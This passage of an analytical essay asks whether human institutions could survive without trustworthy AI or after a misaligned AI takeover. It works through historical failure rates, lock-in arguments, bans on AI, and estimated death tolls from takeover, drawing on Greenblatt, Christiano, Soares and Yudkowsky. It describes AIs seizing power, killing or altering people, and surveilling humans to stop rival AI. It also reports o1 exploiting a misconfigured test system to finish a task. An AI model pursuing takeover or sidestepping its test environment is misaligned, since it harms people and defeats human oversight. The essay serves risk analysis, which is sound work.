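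An order with several AI rulers could be weaker or stronger than one with a single ruler. Ten AIs might keep the peace under a treaty, presumably with rules about who owns what. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of drifting towards a goal that made it attack the others, any one of them would have a 90% chance of staying peaceful for a million years. But if a single attack would wreck the treaty, the treaty would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long. If the other nine could always stop an attacker, the treaty might be sturdier than rule by one AI, because systems with different origins are less likely to share a flaw than copies of the same system. Which case is more realistic depends on whether attack or defence is easier with technologies that nobody has built yet.

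Competition could also produce stability that nobody planned. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and suppress every deviation, or competition in a stable environment could continue until the fittest values became the most common. In the second case, many AI rulers might converge on similar values even as particular rulers and treaties came and went.

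### Hanson's doubts about lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could let those in power preserve their values indefinitely, partly because software need not die. In his review of the book, Hanson replies that immortality is far from enough. He argues that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is also immortal, he says, but its values often change and it reliably rots. He also doubts that AIs would keep their values in a separate module that learning could not change.

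Forethought, which cites the review, answers most of this. Its case rests on resets, supervision and testing, so it would hold even if an AI's values were mixed in with the rest of its thinking. Nations are also a poor guide to an institution that can return its staff to an earlier state, because no country can do that with its citizens. The point about rot is harder to dismiss. Old programs often stop working because everything around them has changed, and an AI regime would have to keep adapting or stop its surroundings from changing. Forethought is right that a dominant institution could choose complete stagnation, which might suit a ruler that wanted to keep things as they were, but not one that wanted to spread through the galaxy.

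Immortality also doesn't explain how anyone would take over. Hanson points out that people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria constantly compete with each other. The only scenario in MacAskill's book that Hanson finds remotely adequate is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of it. This objection matters less if a takeover has already happened, but it still affects who is likely to be ruling. Without foom, a single AI might not get far ahead of the others, so power would more likely pass to many AIs than to one.

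Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth for a long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Forethought concedes that aliens could end an otherwise locked-in order, but expects the first meeting to be billions of years away. Aliens are therefore a good reason to doubt that an institution could last forever, but not that it could last a million years. The main disagreement is about drift, and no AI has governed anything long enough to provide evidence either way.

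MacAskill would like central powers to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values. Hanson's last warning is that such powers could themselves cause the lock-in MacAskill fears. The mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* gives this warning some support, because it starts from a dominant power and works whatever that power's values are.

### What a stable AI regime would mean for human institutions

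A stable regime would tend to make its early treatment of human institutions permanent. Suppose a new ruler has an 80% chance of keeping an existing human court. If one ruler chooses once and then lasts a million years, the court has an 80% chance of lasting as long. If rulers fall every century and each new one chooses again, the court has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten of them. Stability is worse than turnover, however, for a court that the first ruler abolishes. The court would stay abolished under a lasting regime, but if each new ruler had a 5% chance of restoring it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the next ten did.

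The 80% figure for a lasting regime assumes that the ruler continues to want the court. A ruler that merely tolerated the court could have stable goals and still close it, because the best way to pursue those goals will change with circumstances. An AI that wants energy might leave a town and its magistrates alone for five hundred years, then take the land once it had used up everything easier to exploit. A ruler's stability helps a human institution last only if the ruler values the institution for its own sake or has some lasting use for it.

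An institution that the ruler wanted to preserve might still lose the freedom to govern itself. Forethought considers a regime that wants to keep power, obey a human population, and avoid interfering much with what that population believes. If a new technology led people to want a different regime, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. An AI ruler committed to preserving a human parliament would face a similar choice if the members voted to dissolve it. The ruler could respect the vote and lose the parliament, or overrule the vote and keep elections and debates going for a million years in a parliament that had no power to dissolve itself.

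## A human-run world in which no institution can be made to last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider only one outcome in which alignment fails and humans remain in charge, and they think it unlikely.

In this world, states would collect taxes, courts would settle disputes, and most people would expect both to be there next year. Human institutions in general would keep working because the strongest party would be some group of people whom laws and treaties could sometimes bind. But nobody could secure any particular state or court against the things that have always ended them. A few institutions might last a very long time by luck, as the Pandyan dynasty of south India did for around 2,000 years, though no founder could count on it.

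### What brings states down

Forethought lists four causes of past instability to show that each could matter less once loyal AI did an institution's work. Without such AI, most of them would matter as much as they have in the past.

Foreign intervention is one reason institutions fail to last. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years, when it lost a world war. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Forethought cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

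People could in principle set up a world government without advanced AI. No foreign state could threaten it, but it might still fall for other reasons. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of agrarian states in the Old World, 30% of states collapsed from internal crises and growing neighbours annexed the rest. Larger states were more likely to have an internal crisis, and all of the largest empires ended that way. Simulated farming societies are weak evidence about a modern world government, but the result suggests that having no rivals may not be enough to make a state last.

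Rulers also age and die. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, the disc of the sun, and gave his buildings names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and pulled down many of his monuments. In democracies, similar change happens more slowly, as each generation of voters replaces the last.

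It is hard to say how much ageing matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Forethought mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right. Most dictators may lose power for other reasons before they grow old, while the leader's death is the main danger left to a regime that has dealt with its enemies. If so, a cure for ageing would mainly help the most secure regimes.

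New technology can favour new values. Farming brought large groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped spread Protestantism. Forethought expects such changes to end at technological maturity, the point at which people have invented every major technology. Without AI to speed up research, a human-run world would probably take much longer to get there.

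Finally, there is rebellion. Sometimes the army or the security forces overthrow the government or stand aside while others do it, and sometimes rebels are strong enough to win even against loyal troops. Forethought's remedy for disloyal troops is to replace them with AI that shares the regime's goals. Rulers without such AI would still depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. (Coups can also preserve a system, when officers remove a leader who was about to change it.)

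Rulers also attack the rules they govern under, a threat that Forethought's list doesn't mention separately. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) treats ambitious executives as the main threat to constitutions. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have kept President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. No outside body enforces a constitution the way a court enforces a contract, so it holds only if enough people expect others to join them in resisting a breach. A written text helps because everyone can see what counts as a breach. War and other crises make a breach more tempting because they increase the disadvantages of staying within the rules.

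### How long institutions have lasted

Researchers have measured how long several kinds of institution survive, and their figures can be converted into failure rates. Elkins and colleagues counted 792 national constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. States had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimate that more than half of all constitutions last less than twenty years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of nineteen years.

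People sometimes quote the nineteen years as an average lifespan, but it is a median. If the failure rate never changed, half of all constitutions would end within nineteen years at a rate of

ln 2 / 19 ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6% a year, and the mean lifespan would be about 27 years. Published means are lower. The abstract of another version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives 17 years, and Ginsburg mentions 16 in the University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007). A likely reason is that a simple average counts a constitution still in force as if its life had ended on the day of the count.

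How long constitutions last varies widely by region. They last about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America, according to the Illinois article. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar at Liverpool, found a mean of 43 years for the 95 constitutions that Western Europe, the United States and Canada have produced, and those now in force there are 105 years old on average. A constitution's risk of death rises until about age fifteen and then falls steadily, according to a chart in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), taken from the book by Elkins and his co-authors. An old constitution is therefore more likely to last than a constant death rate of 3.6% implies.

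Replacing a constitution also need not change much for the people living under it. Elkins and colleagues count a replacement whenever a state adopts a new text without following the old one's amendment procedure. By that measure the Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844 and stayed authoritarian throughout. Chile kept the 1980 constitution of Pinochet's dictatorship, heavily amended, when it returned to democracy. A constitution can also stop working in practice while formally in force, and the count would miss that.

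Empires last longer. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which means that an empire's chance of collapsing does not depend on its age. He had data on 41 empires with a mean life of 220 years, as Discover's *The Fall of Empires as an Exponential Distribution* reports. A mean of 220 years implies a failure rate of 0.45% a year, so the chance of lasting a thousand years is

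exp(−1000/220) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires and got a mean of 298 years, which raises the chance of a millennium to 3.5%. At least five of his empires did last that long, close to the six or so that this predicts.

These averages depend on what counts as one empire. Ciliberti's data list each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire but do not split the Roman or Byzantine empire when the dynasty changed. Counting China the same way as Rome would give fewer, longer-lived empires. All of Arbesman's empires date from before about 600 CE, so none had gunpowder or a printing press.

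Surviving for centuries doesn't make an empire safer. Ciliberti's explanation is that an empire's rivals keep adapting too, so it has to keep up with them however old it is. He also found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed near their greatest size until they collapsed, so their subjects would have had little warning from lost territory.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, argue that empires do wear out. They describe an empire's territory x with the equation

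dx/dt = rx(1 − exp(αt)),

where t is the time since the empire's peak, r sets how fast it expands, and α is the rate at which the burden of running it grows. Before the peak t is negative and territory grows. Afterwards the burden outweighs the gains from expansion and territory shrinks. For Britain the best fit has the burden growing by about 7% a year. Britain's Colonial Service went from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, a growth rate of 5–7% a year.

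The equation fits all fourteen of their empires, but they chose only empires that had already declined, and the equation can't describe one that never does. They also removed sudden losses from the data as probable quirks of record-keeping. At least one of those losses was real, because Portugal lost 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, when Brazil became independent. Even if Roman and colleagues are right about individual empires, Arbesman's pattern could still hold for empires as a group. If some empires wear out in fifty years and others in five hundred, their combined lifetimes can look as though age had no effect on an empire's risk of ending.

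Listed companies have shorter lives. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets from 1950 to 2009. About 5–6% disappeared each year whatever their age, and half were gone after roughly a decade. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy for less than 5%. A merged company's factories may keep running under another name, so these figures exaggerate how fragile business is.

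The table shows what each rate would mean if it never changed.

| Institution | Typical life | Failure rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies (Daepp and colleagues) | half gone in about a decade | 5–6% | under 1% | effectively zero |
| National constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | half gone in 19 years | 3.6% | 3% | effectively zero |
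| Empires (Arbesman) | mean of 220 years | 0.45% | 63% | 1% |
| Empires (Ciliberti) | mean of 298 years | 0.34% | 71% | 3.5% |

Failure rates would not stay constant in every case. Besides the constitutions that grow safer with age, *Cliophysics* finds countries whose political systems have a U-shaped failure rate, which is high when they are new, then flat, then rises again as they lose legitimacy. But these corrections are small compared with how far failure rates would need to fall. Even Ciliberti's empires failed at more than thirty thousand times the rate that would give an institution a good chance of lasting a million years.

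Forethought warns against treating this record as strong evidence that stability is impossible, since the causes of past collapses could disappear. That warning is reasonable for a world with aligned AI. But if people have no AI they can trust to maintain their institutions, the main reason to discount history no longer applies, and past failure rates are probably the best guide available.

### If events moved faster

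The old rates could also be too low. Forethought points out that AGI might think much faster than people do, and that wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and technological progress, both of which faster thinking would speed up. If everything that topples an empire happened ten times as fast, a mean life of 220 years would become 22. Over sixty years, a person would then live through

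60/22 ≈ 2.7

collapses on average, instead of 0.27, assuming that a similar state replaced each one that fell. The chance of seeing at least one would rise from 24% to 93%. Constitutions would fare worse still, with half of them gone in under two years.

Assuming a uniform speed-up is probably too simple, because a faster economy doesn't make presidents age faster or bring children to voting age sooner. Suppose half of an empire's failure rate came from processes that sped up tenfold and the other half didn't change. The mean lifespan would then be 40 years, and a person would see about 1.5 collapses in sixty years, still more than five times the old figure.

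Forethought also quotes a more extreme case from Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a society of emulated human minds running on computers. A typical emulation might experience a thousand years in one ordinary year, and Hanson finds it hard to offer much assurance that such a society would stay stable over tens of thousands of years of its own time. If its states lasted 220 of those subjective years, each would last about eighty days of ordinary time. Anyone who owned property there would need their ownership to survive four or five changes of regime every ordinary year.

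Forethought argues that the speed-up might lead rulers to invest in stability early, because they could need it just to stay in power for a normal lifetime. In a human-run world without trustworthy AI, rulers would have the same motive but lack the means. But the speed-up requires AI that does a large share of the world's thinking, so whether it happens depends on how the human-run world came about.

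### How such a world could come about

People might decide not to build highly capable AI, or they might try and fail. They might also build AI that does much of the world's work but remains too weak to take over.

A technical stall would be the easiest of these to live with, because nobody would have to enforce it and history would probably go on at its usual speed. But it would last only until somebody found the missing idea, and nobody could know how close that was. Even if the chance of a breakthrough were only 1% a year, the stall would probably end within a century.

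A stall in AI progress would not necessarily rule out lasting institutions. Forethought thinks extreme stability might be possible with AI well below the human level in some areas, or even with the right combination of other technologies. Even without AGI, a government that could watch everyone cheaply and depended on very few people might become much harder to overthrow than any in history.

Useful but weak AI would make the economy change faster and faster. Meanwhile, people would have to catch each failure before it spread, as Carlsmith imagines them doing. They would also be under pressure to make the AI stronger, because a company or army that did so would gain on its rivals.

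This arrangement might not last, because the AI could become too strong to control and take power, or people could become good enough at controlling it to make their institutions last. Forethought suggests that even a dominant institution might not need perfectly aligned AI for all its essential work, because it could supervise some systems or spread a task among several that were unlikely to fail together. People who can reliably supervise weak AI therefore already have part of what they need to build a stable institution.

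This affects how long such a human-run world could last. Forethought observes that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of an AI takeover and a 0.5% chance that some group of humans builds an institution that lasts. The world would then stay human-run and unstable for a hundred years on average, with about a 5% chance of staying that way for three hundred. For it to stay that way for a million years, both chances would have to fall almost to zero and remain there, and whatever kept them there would itself be a lasting feature of that world.

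I think this is the best argument that failed alignment would not lead to business as usual. It applies to where history ends up, and is much weaker for the next few generations, because the human-run world could easily outlast everyone now alive.

### A ban that has to keep working

The exception that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow, a ban on building or deploying highly capable AI, is the only route that people could choose. But like any other institution in this world, a ban would eventually fail. With a failure rate of 2% a year, lower than that of a typical constitution, it would have about a 14% chance of lasting a century. If it were as durable as one of Arbesman's empires, the chance would be 63%. A 90% chance would require a failure rate of about 0.1% a year.

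A lapsed ban would not necessarily lead to disaster, though, because governments could notice the lapse and renew the ban before anyone had built a dangerous system. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of lapsing each year, and each lapse carries a 10% chance that somebody builds such a system before governments restore the ban. The annual risk is then 0.2%, which gives an 82% chance of getting through a century but only a 14% chance of getting through a thousand years. The 10% figure would probably rise over time. If better algorithms let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run, even a short lapse could give somebody enough time to build it.

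The things that bring down states could also bring down a ban. A country outside the agreement might press ahead and frighten the members into following. A new leader might not share the fears of the one who signed. Cheaper computers might put a forbidden project within reach of people no inspector was watching, and the officials enforcing the ban might decide their own country deserved an exception.

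Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions last longer when the public has accepted them through a process it regards as legitimate, and when they are fairly easy to amend. This suggests that a ban would last longer if it won wide consent at the start, defined violations clearly enough for other governments to recognise them, and had limits that were easy to update as the technology changed.

Easy amendment has a drawback, however. In the fifteen years or so before 2007, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so that they could be re-elected. The constitutions survived without their original limits on presidents' terms. A ban on advanced AI could likewise survive in name only, if governments raised the permitted level of capability a little at each review until the ban no longer excluded anything dangerous. Mexico shows that a firm limit can hold,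 since no president had got round its one-term rule between 1917 and the time Elkins and colleagues were writing. Ninety years is a long time for a constitutional rule, but a ban might have to hold for much longer.

### Room to correct mistakes, and what it costs

A world without lasting institutions would at least have no lasting tyranny. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years, and Akhenaten's religion did not last long after his death. An institution with similar aims and a reliable supply of loyal AI might never have ended. Thomas Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire often because he thought the dead should not rule the living, and in this world the dead could not rule for long. People who discovered that their grandparents had been wrong about something important could expect a chance to correct the mistake.

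Good arrangements would be just as hard to keep. When Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features, a replacement constitution had a correlation of 0.53 with the one before it, while an amended constitution had a correlation of 0.98 with its earlier version. A new constitution keeps a good deal of the old one, but nobody can be sure which parts. If each replacement had a 90% chance of keeping some basic right, and replacements came every 27 years, there would be only a 15% chance that the right would last five hundred years, or about eighteen replacements, without a break. People might well regain the right after losing it, but those who lived in between would not have it.

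War is a greater danger because it can do damage that no later government can repair. Forethought notes that many groups would agree that some things must never happen even once, such as the use of weapons powerful enough to make civilisation collapse. If there were ten great powers, and each lasted 220 years on average before another took its place, one would fall about every 22 years. If each fall carried a 1% chance of such a war, the chance of at least one over a hundred falls would be 63%. That many falls would take about 2,200 years at the historical rate, but only 220 if events moved ten times as fast.

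The freedom to correct mistakes would itself have no lasting protection. Any regime that found a way to make itself permanent could end that freedom, and the regimes most eager to look for a way might have the worst aims. Forethought suggests that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming locked in. One possibility is an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. It would protect people's ability to change their minds without deciding for them what to think. But building it might take some of the same methods as building a permanent tyranny, and people in this world would not have those methods.

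## Whether people would survive the takeover

If misaligned AIs take over, human institutions can last only as long as there are people for them to serve. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. That average includes the extinction cases. On these estimates, in the 75% of takeovers that leave survivors, about 35% of people die on average and more than five billion survive.

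He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but the notes are useful because he breaks the estimate into parts that a reader can check and change.

### Three causes of death

The takeover itself could kill people. Killing large numbers might make an AI more likely to win, or help it keep power while humans were still a slight threat. Other AIs might also kill many people in failed attempts. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, since a weak AI would be less sure of winning without killing. An AI might also limit the killing, for instance because it wanted human allies for a while. Even a very violent takeover might leave survivors. A researcher at the think tank RAND argues in Scientific American that an AI that launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably still not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread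 out.

Industrial expansion could kill people after the fighting was over, or without any fighting. Even if they had no ill will toward people, AIs that built factories and power stations as fast as they could might boil the oceans, break up the biosphere for energy and materials, or eventually take the whole planet apart.

Some AIs might actively want to kill people, or alter them in ways that amount to killing them, because humans feature heavily in AI training and a misaligned AI could end up with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the humans now alive. He counts some alterations as death, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to make them approve of it. A parliament could therefore keep meeting and voting for centuries with members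 he would count as dead.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | 5% | about 25% |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | no figure, but an 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or to 22% if the causes are independent. In the cases where somebody survives, Greenblatt's figures imply that expansion kills about 16% of people and the takeover about 21% of the rest, which comes to 34%. Deliberate killing accounts for the remainder of his 35%. The expected share of people killed is then

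0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

### The assumption that matters most

Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion depends on whether the AIs have even a slight motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that they do, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. He lowers the 20% to 15% because some AIs might care much more than slightly. The chance that people survive the expansion is then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and he adds a little for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

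The 15% for extinction equals the chance that the AIs have no motive at all to keep people alive. This fits his starting point that AIs with all the power and no such motive would end up killing everybody.

The chance of extinction depends mostly on the AI's motive. One reader who replied to the notes put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5%, and treating the causes as independent, raises the chance of extinction from 22% to 89%. Doubling the chance that the takeover itself kills everyone, from 5% to 10%, raises it from 22% to only 27%.

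These are one researcher's rough judgements, and they have changed. An earlier estimate, apparently also Greenblatt's, was a one in three chance that AIs would kill literally everyone after a takeover. He later revised it to a 20% chance that they would kill more than 99% of people.

### What it would cost to spare people

Keeping people alive would slow the AIs' industrialisation a little. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Delay matters to an AI seeking as many resources as possible, because the expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But AIs could spread through space for billions of years, and a month is only about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years. Greenblatt concludes that sparing people would probably reduce the resources the AIs could eventually use by well under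 a billionth.

In a comment on Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier suggested that keeping humans alive would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AIs' resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources, he points out, is about $100 a year. Most societies would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If AIs had interests as varied as ours, keeping humans alive could easily be one of them.

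An AI with a slight motive to spare humans might still not do so. It might care too much about the next month to wait, though Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also be less interested in a takeover and more willing to accept deals from humans. It might also never get round to sparing them, just as people seldom get round to favours they would gladly do for a penny.

Competition seems more worrying. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Going a couple of days faster gains almost nothing for the AIs as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share. People might therefore be safer under a single AI than under several rivals, unless the rivals could agree to slow down.

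### Why a low price may not be enough

In 2024, Yudkowsky replied to a cruder version of the cost argument, which claims that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published his reply, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would lose them about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault wouldn't send a stranger $77 unless he wanted to, even though he wouldn't miss it.

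That is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone, and Yudkowsky says he is refuting only that argument. It doesn't answer Greenblatt, whose argument depends on the AI having a motive to keep people alive as well as needing few resources to do it. They largely agree about the resources. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI that wanted people alive could easily spare the energy.

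Christiano thinks that fast-growing industry would wreck Earth's climate, and that this danger is more important and more plausible than the shell.

Yudkowsky expects some AI to want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts, because companies train AIs to solve hard problems and this training rewards persistence. When OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could break into a piece of software, the software failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the testing system and used it to start the software and get the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is only weak evidence about what an AI would do with a star. But not every AI has to be greedy for expansion to happen. Greenblatt observes that if several AIs hold power, one that wants to expand quickly will do so unless the others agree on a limit or stop it.

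### Whether AIs would care even slightly

Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them even if it had plenty of energy, because it could burn the biosphere for energy as well as collect sunlight. It would also have a security problem, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them all. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that assigning several superintelligent AI police to every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

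Soares assumes that the AI would be indifferent to humans, and he accepts that he has not defended this assumption in the post. He thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it became far more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment. He also doubts that slight concern would preserve us. People who protect a wilderness might still change it a great deal, for example to stop wild animals suffering. Similarly, an AI that cared about something rather like humans might replace us with beings it preferred.

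Christiano answers that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let anyone be confident an AI wouldn't care about people at all. Preferences seem to form messily, and there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He also points out that evolution did not select humans for kindness to weak creatures, yet people spend more than a millionth of their resources on them. Humans are only one example, but AIs learn partly by imitating them.

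AIs with no kindness might still keep people alive because somebody else wanted them to. Greenblatt suggests that aliens might eventually compensate them for it. He also suggests acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. Christiano says that humans elsewhere who kept control of their own AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that treated people well. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to treat people well.

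If kindness and outside payment were independent and each had a 60% chance of being present, there would be an 84% chance of at least one, close to Greenblatt's 85%. Someone who rejected the trading arguments entirely would be left with only the 60% chance of kindness, and their estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 22% to about 45%. Soares says one form of acausal cooperation has always looked like mumbo-jumbo to him, although he finds it plausible that AIs would store our brain states and sell them to aliens.

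Nobody can settle this with present evidence. But someone who is 99% sure that everyone would die has to be nearly certain that each of these motives would be missing or would fail to keep anyone alive, and that seems overconfident.

### Other estimates

Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He separately guessed a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one, which gives the same ratio. He asked readers to treat such numbers as having half a significant figure. In 2026 Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris wrote that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates, but their views aren't independent evidence because they work together.

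Most other recent figures are estimates of something other than human survival. People in the industry quote their "p(doom)", a personal guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean extinction and others don't. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom. Two people could both say 20%, one meaning the chance that everybody dies and the other the chance that everybody lives under AI rule.

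Growiec and Prettner also cite a March 2026 forecast by Metaculus users, who gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points of it from AI. To compare this with Greenblatt's 25%, we would need to know how likely the same forecasters thought a takeover was. An estimate of 12% would match Greenblatt's figure, while 4% would mean they expected three in four takeovers to kill nearly everyone. The Metaculus figure is probably too low in any case, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival would not be alive to be penalized, so they have little incentive to avoid that error.

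Another approach is to look at what happened to existing species when a more capable one appeared. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected cases such as the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and the island birds killed off by invasive mammals. The share of species lost ranged from 0% to 67%, with a weighted mean of 6.7%. AIs differ from invasive mammals in too many ways for this to be strong evidence. It also only covers the survival of species, and a species can survive losing most of its members and nearly all of its land, which would end most institutions.

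### Staying alive afterwards

People could survive the takeover and die out later. Growiec and Prettner allow for this with a yearly risk of human extinction that can change over time, much like an institution's failure rate. Greenblatt's 25% covers only extinction within 300 years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity would have a 38% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand, and the odds for any human institution could be no higher. But the risk is unlikely to be even. Greenblatt expects most deaths in the first few years, and people still alive once the AIs had finished building might be fairly safe.

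Definitions of survival also differ on whether there must be later generations. The earlier odds that appear to be Greenblatt's did not count it as killing if AIs let everyone live a normal lifespan but didn't let human civilisation continue afterwards. Courts and hospitals might work well in such a world, serving fewer people each year until no one was left.

### What the survivors might be left with

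Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping people alive by how much of the AIs' resources each would use. Scanning people's brains and running them as emulated minds, or uploads, would use the least, perhaps about a trillionth. He counts this as survival only for people who would accept it on reflection. Keeping human bodies alive in shelters would use more, and preserving Earth would use the most, though probably less than a billionth.

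An AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might do so in whatever way used the fewest resources, and its choice would matter to institutions. A court of uploads would depend on the rulers for the computer it ran on, and the rulers could pause the judges during a hearing or restore them from a copy made before an unwelcome ruling. Elections among uploads would need new rules, because a candidate could make enough copies of himself to outvote everyone else. In a shelter, whoever controlled the air and food would have more power than any magistrate, and land registers would describe places that no longer existed. Today's institutions could carry on in much the same way, with the same buildings, records and borders, only if the AI left Earth intact.

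Self-government doesn't fit on this scale because it limits what the AI may do. An AI that sets aside a shelter or a planet for humans gives up some resources, but it can still do as it likes with everything else, including the people inside. In most years, letting humans govern themselves might make no difference to the AI. But if they decided something it couldn't accept, it might have to give up a great deal, and it couldn't know how much in advance because the humans would be making the decisions.

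AI rulers could therefore keep people alive, even on generous terms, without letting them govern themselves. They might leave Earth intact but manage every detail of life on it. They could also run humanity as uploads on one small computer and never interfere with the uploads' decisions. The choice would depend on why they were keeping people alive. An AI that placed a high value on human lives might take over any government that seemed likely to start a war. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs might instead respect the boundaries of existing beings, without caring about humans in particular or wanting to create more of them. Such an AI might give people very little, but it would have more reason to leave their decisions alone.

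Even then, the rulers would probably make an exception for AI research, though a human government might still decide everything else. If humans might build a rival superintelligence, the rulers would want to forbid it and watch for attempts. The guards Shulman describes would need few resources, which removes one reason for killing people, but they would also be a police force that no human court could overrule.

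### How many people an institution needs

Two people can keep a marriage going and a few dozen can hold a village assembly, but a legal system needs many more. Suppose a country has one judge for every 10,000 people. Fifty thousand survivors would include about five judges, enough for one to hear a trial and three others to hear an appeal. Five thousand survivors would more likely than not include no judge. They could appoint a sensible person to the role, but in a group that small the judge would often know both parties.

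A particular institution could stop working even if many people survived. The United States Supreme Court needs six of its nine justices to hear a case. If each had an independent 65% chance of surviving, the court would keep its quorum about 61% of the time. Filling the empty seats would require a president and a Senate. Deaths would probably be clustered rather than independent, because an AI attacking a state might begin with its capital. That could leave nobody with the authority to appoint new justices, even if many lawyers survived.

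If 35% of people died, the survivors would also have to deal with nearly fifty years' worth of ordinary deaths at once. Both parties would still be alive in only about 42% of contracts between two individuals, again assuming independent deaths. Courts built to handle a steady flow of wills and disputes might have to give up their usual procedures or leave most claims unsettled.

Contact between survivors matters as much as their number. Four billion people on an intact Earth could keep currencies, treaties and national governments. If the same four billion lived in 40,000 sealed shelters of 100,000 people, each shelter could have a town council, but without some way to communicate they could not hold a national election or enforce one shelter's court rulings in another. The AI rulers would presumably run any link between the shelters and could cut it at any time.

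## Whether AI rulers would need human institutions

AI rulers with no kindness towards people might still keep human institutions going because they needed them. Computers need chips, electricity, cooling water and spare parts, which people now supply through companies, utilities, ports and governments. An AI that seized power while this was still true would depend on its subjects, who could ask for something in return. This argument applies even if the AI is not aligned, but only for as long as it depends on people.

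### Trade instead of conflict
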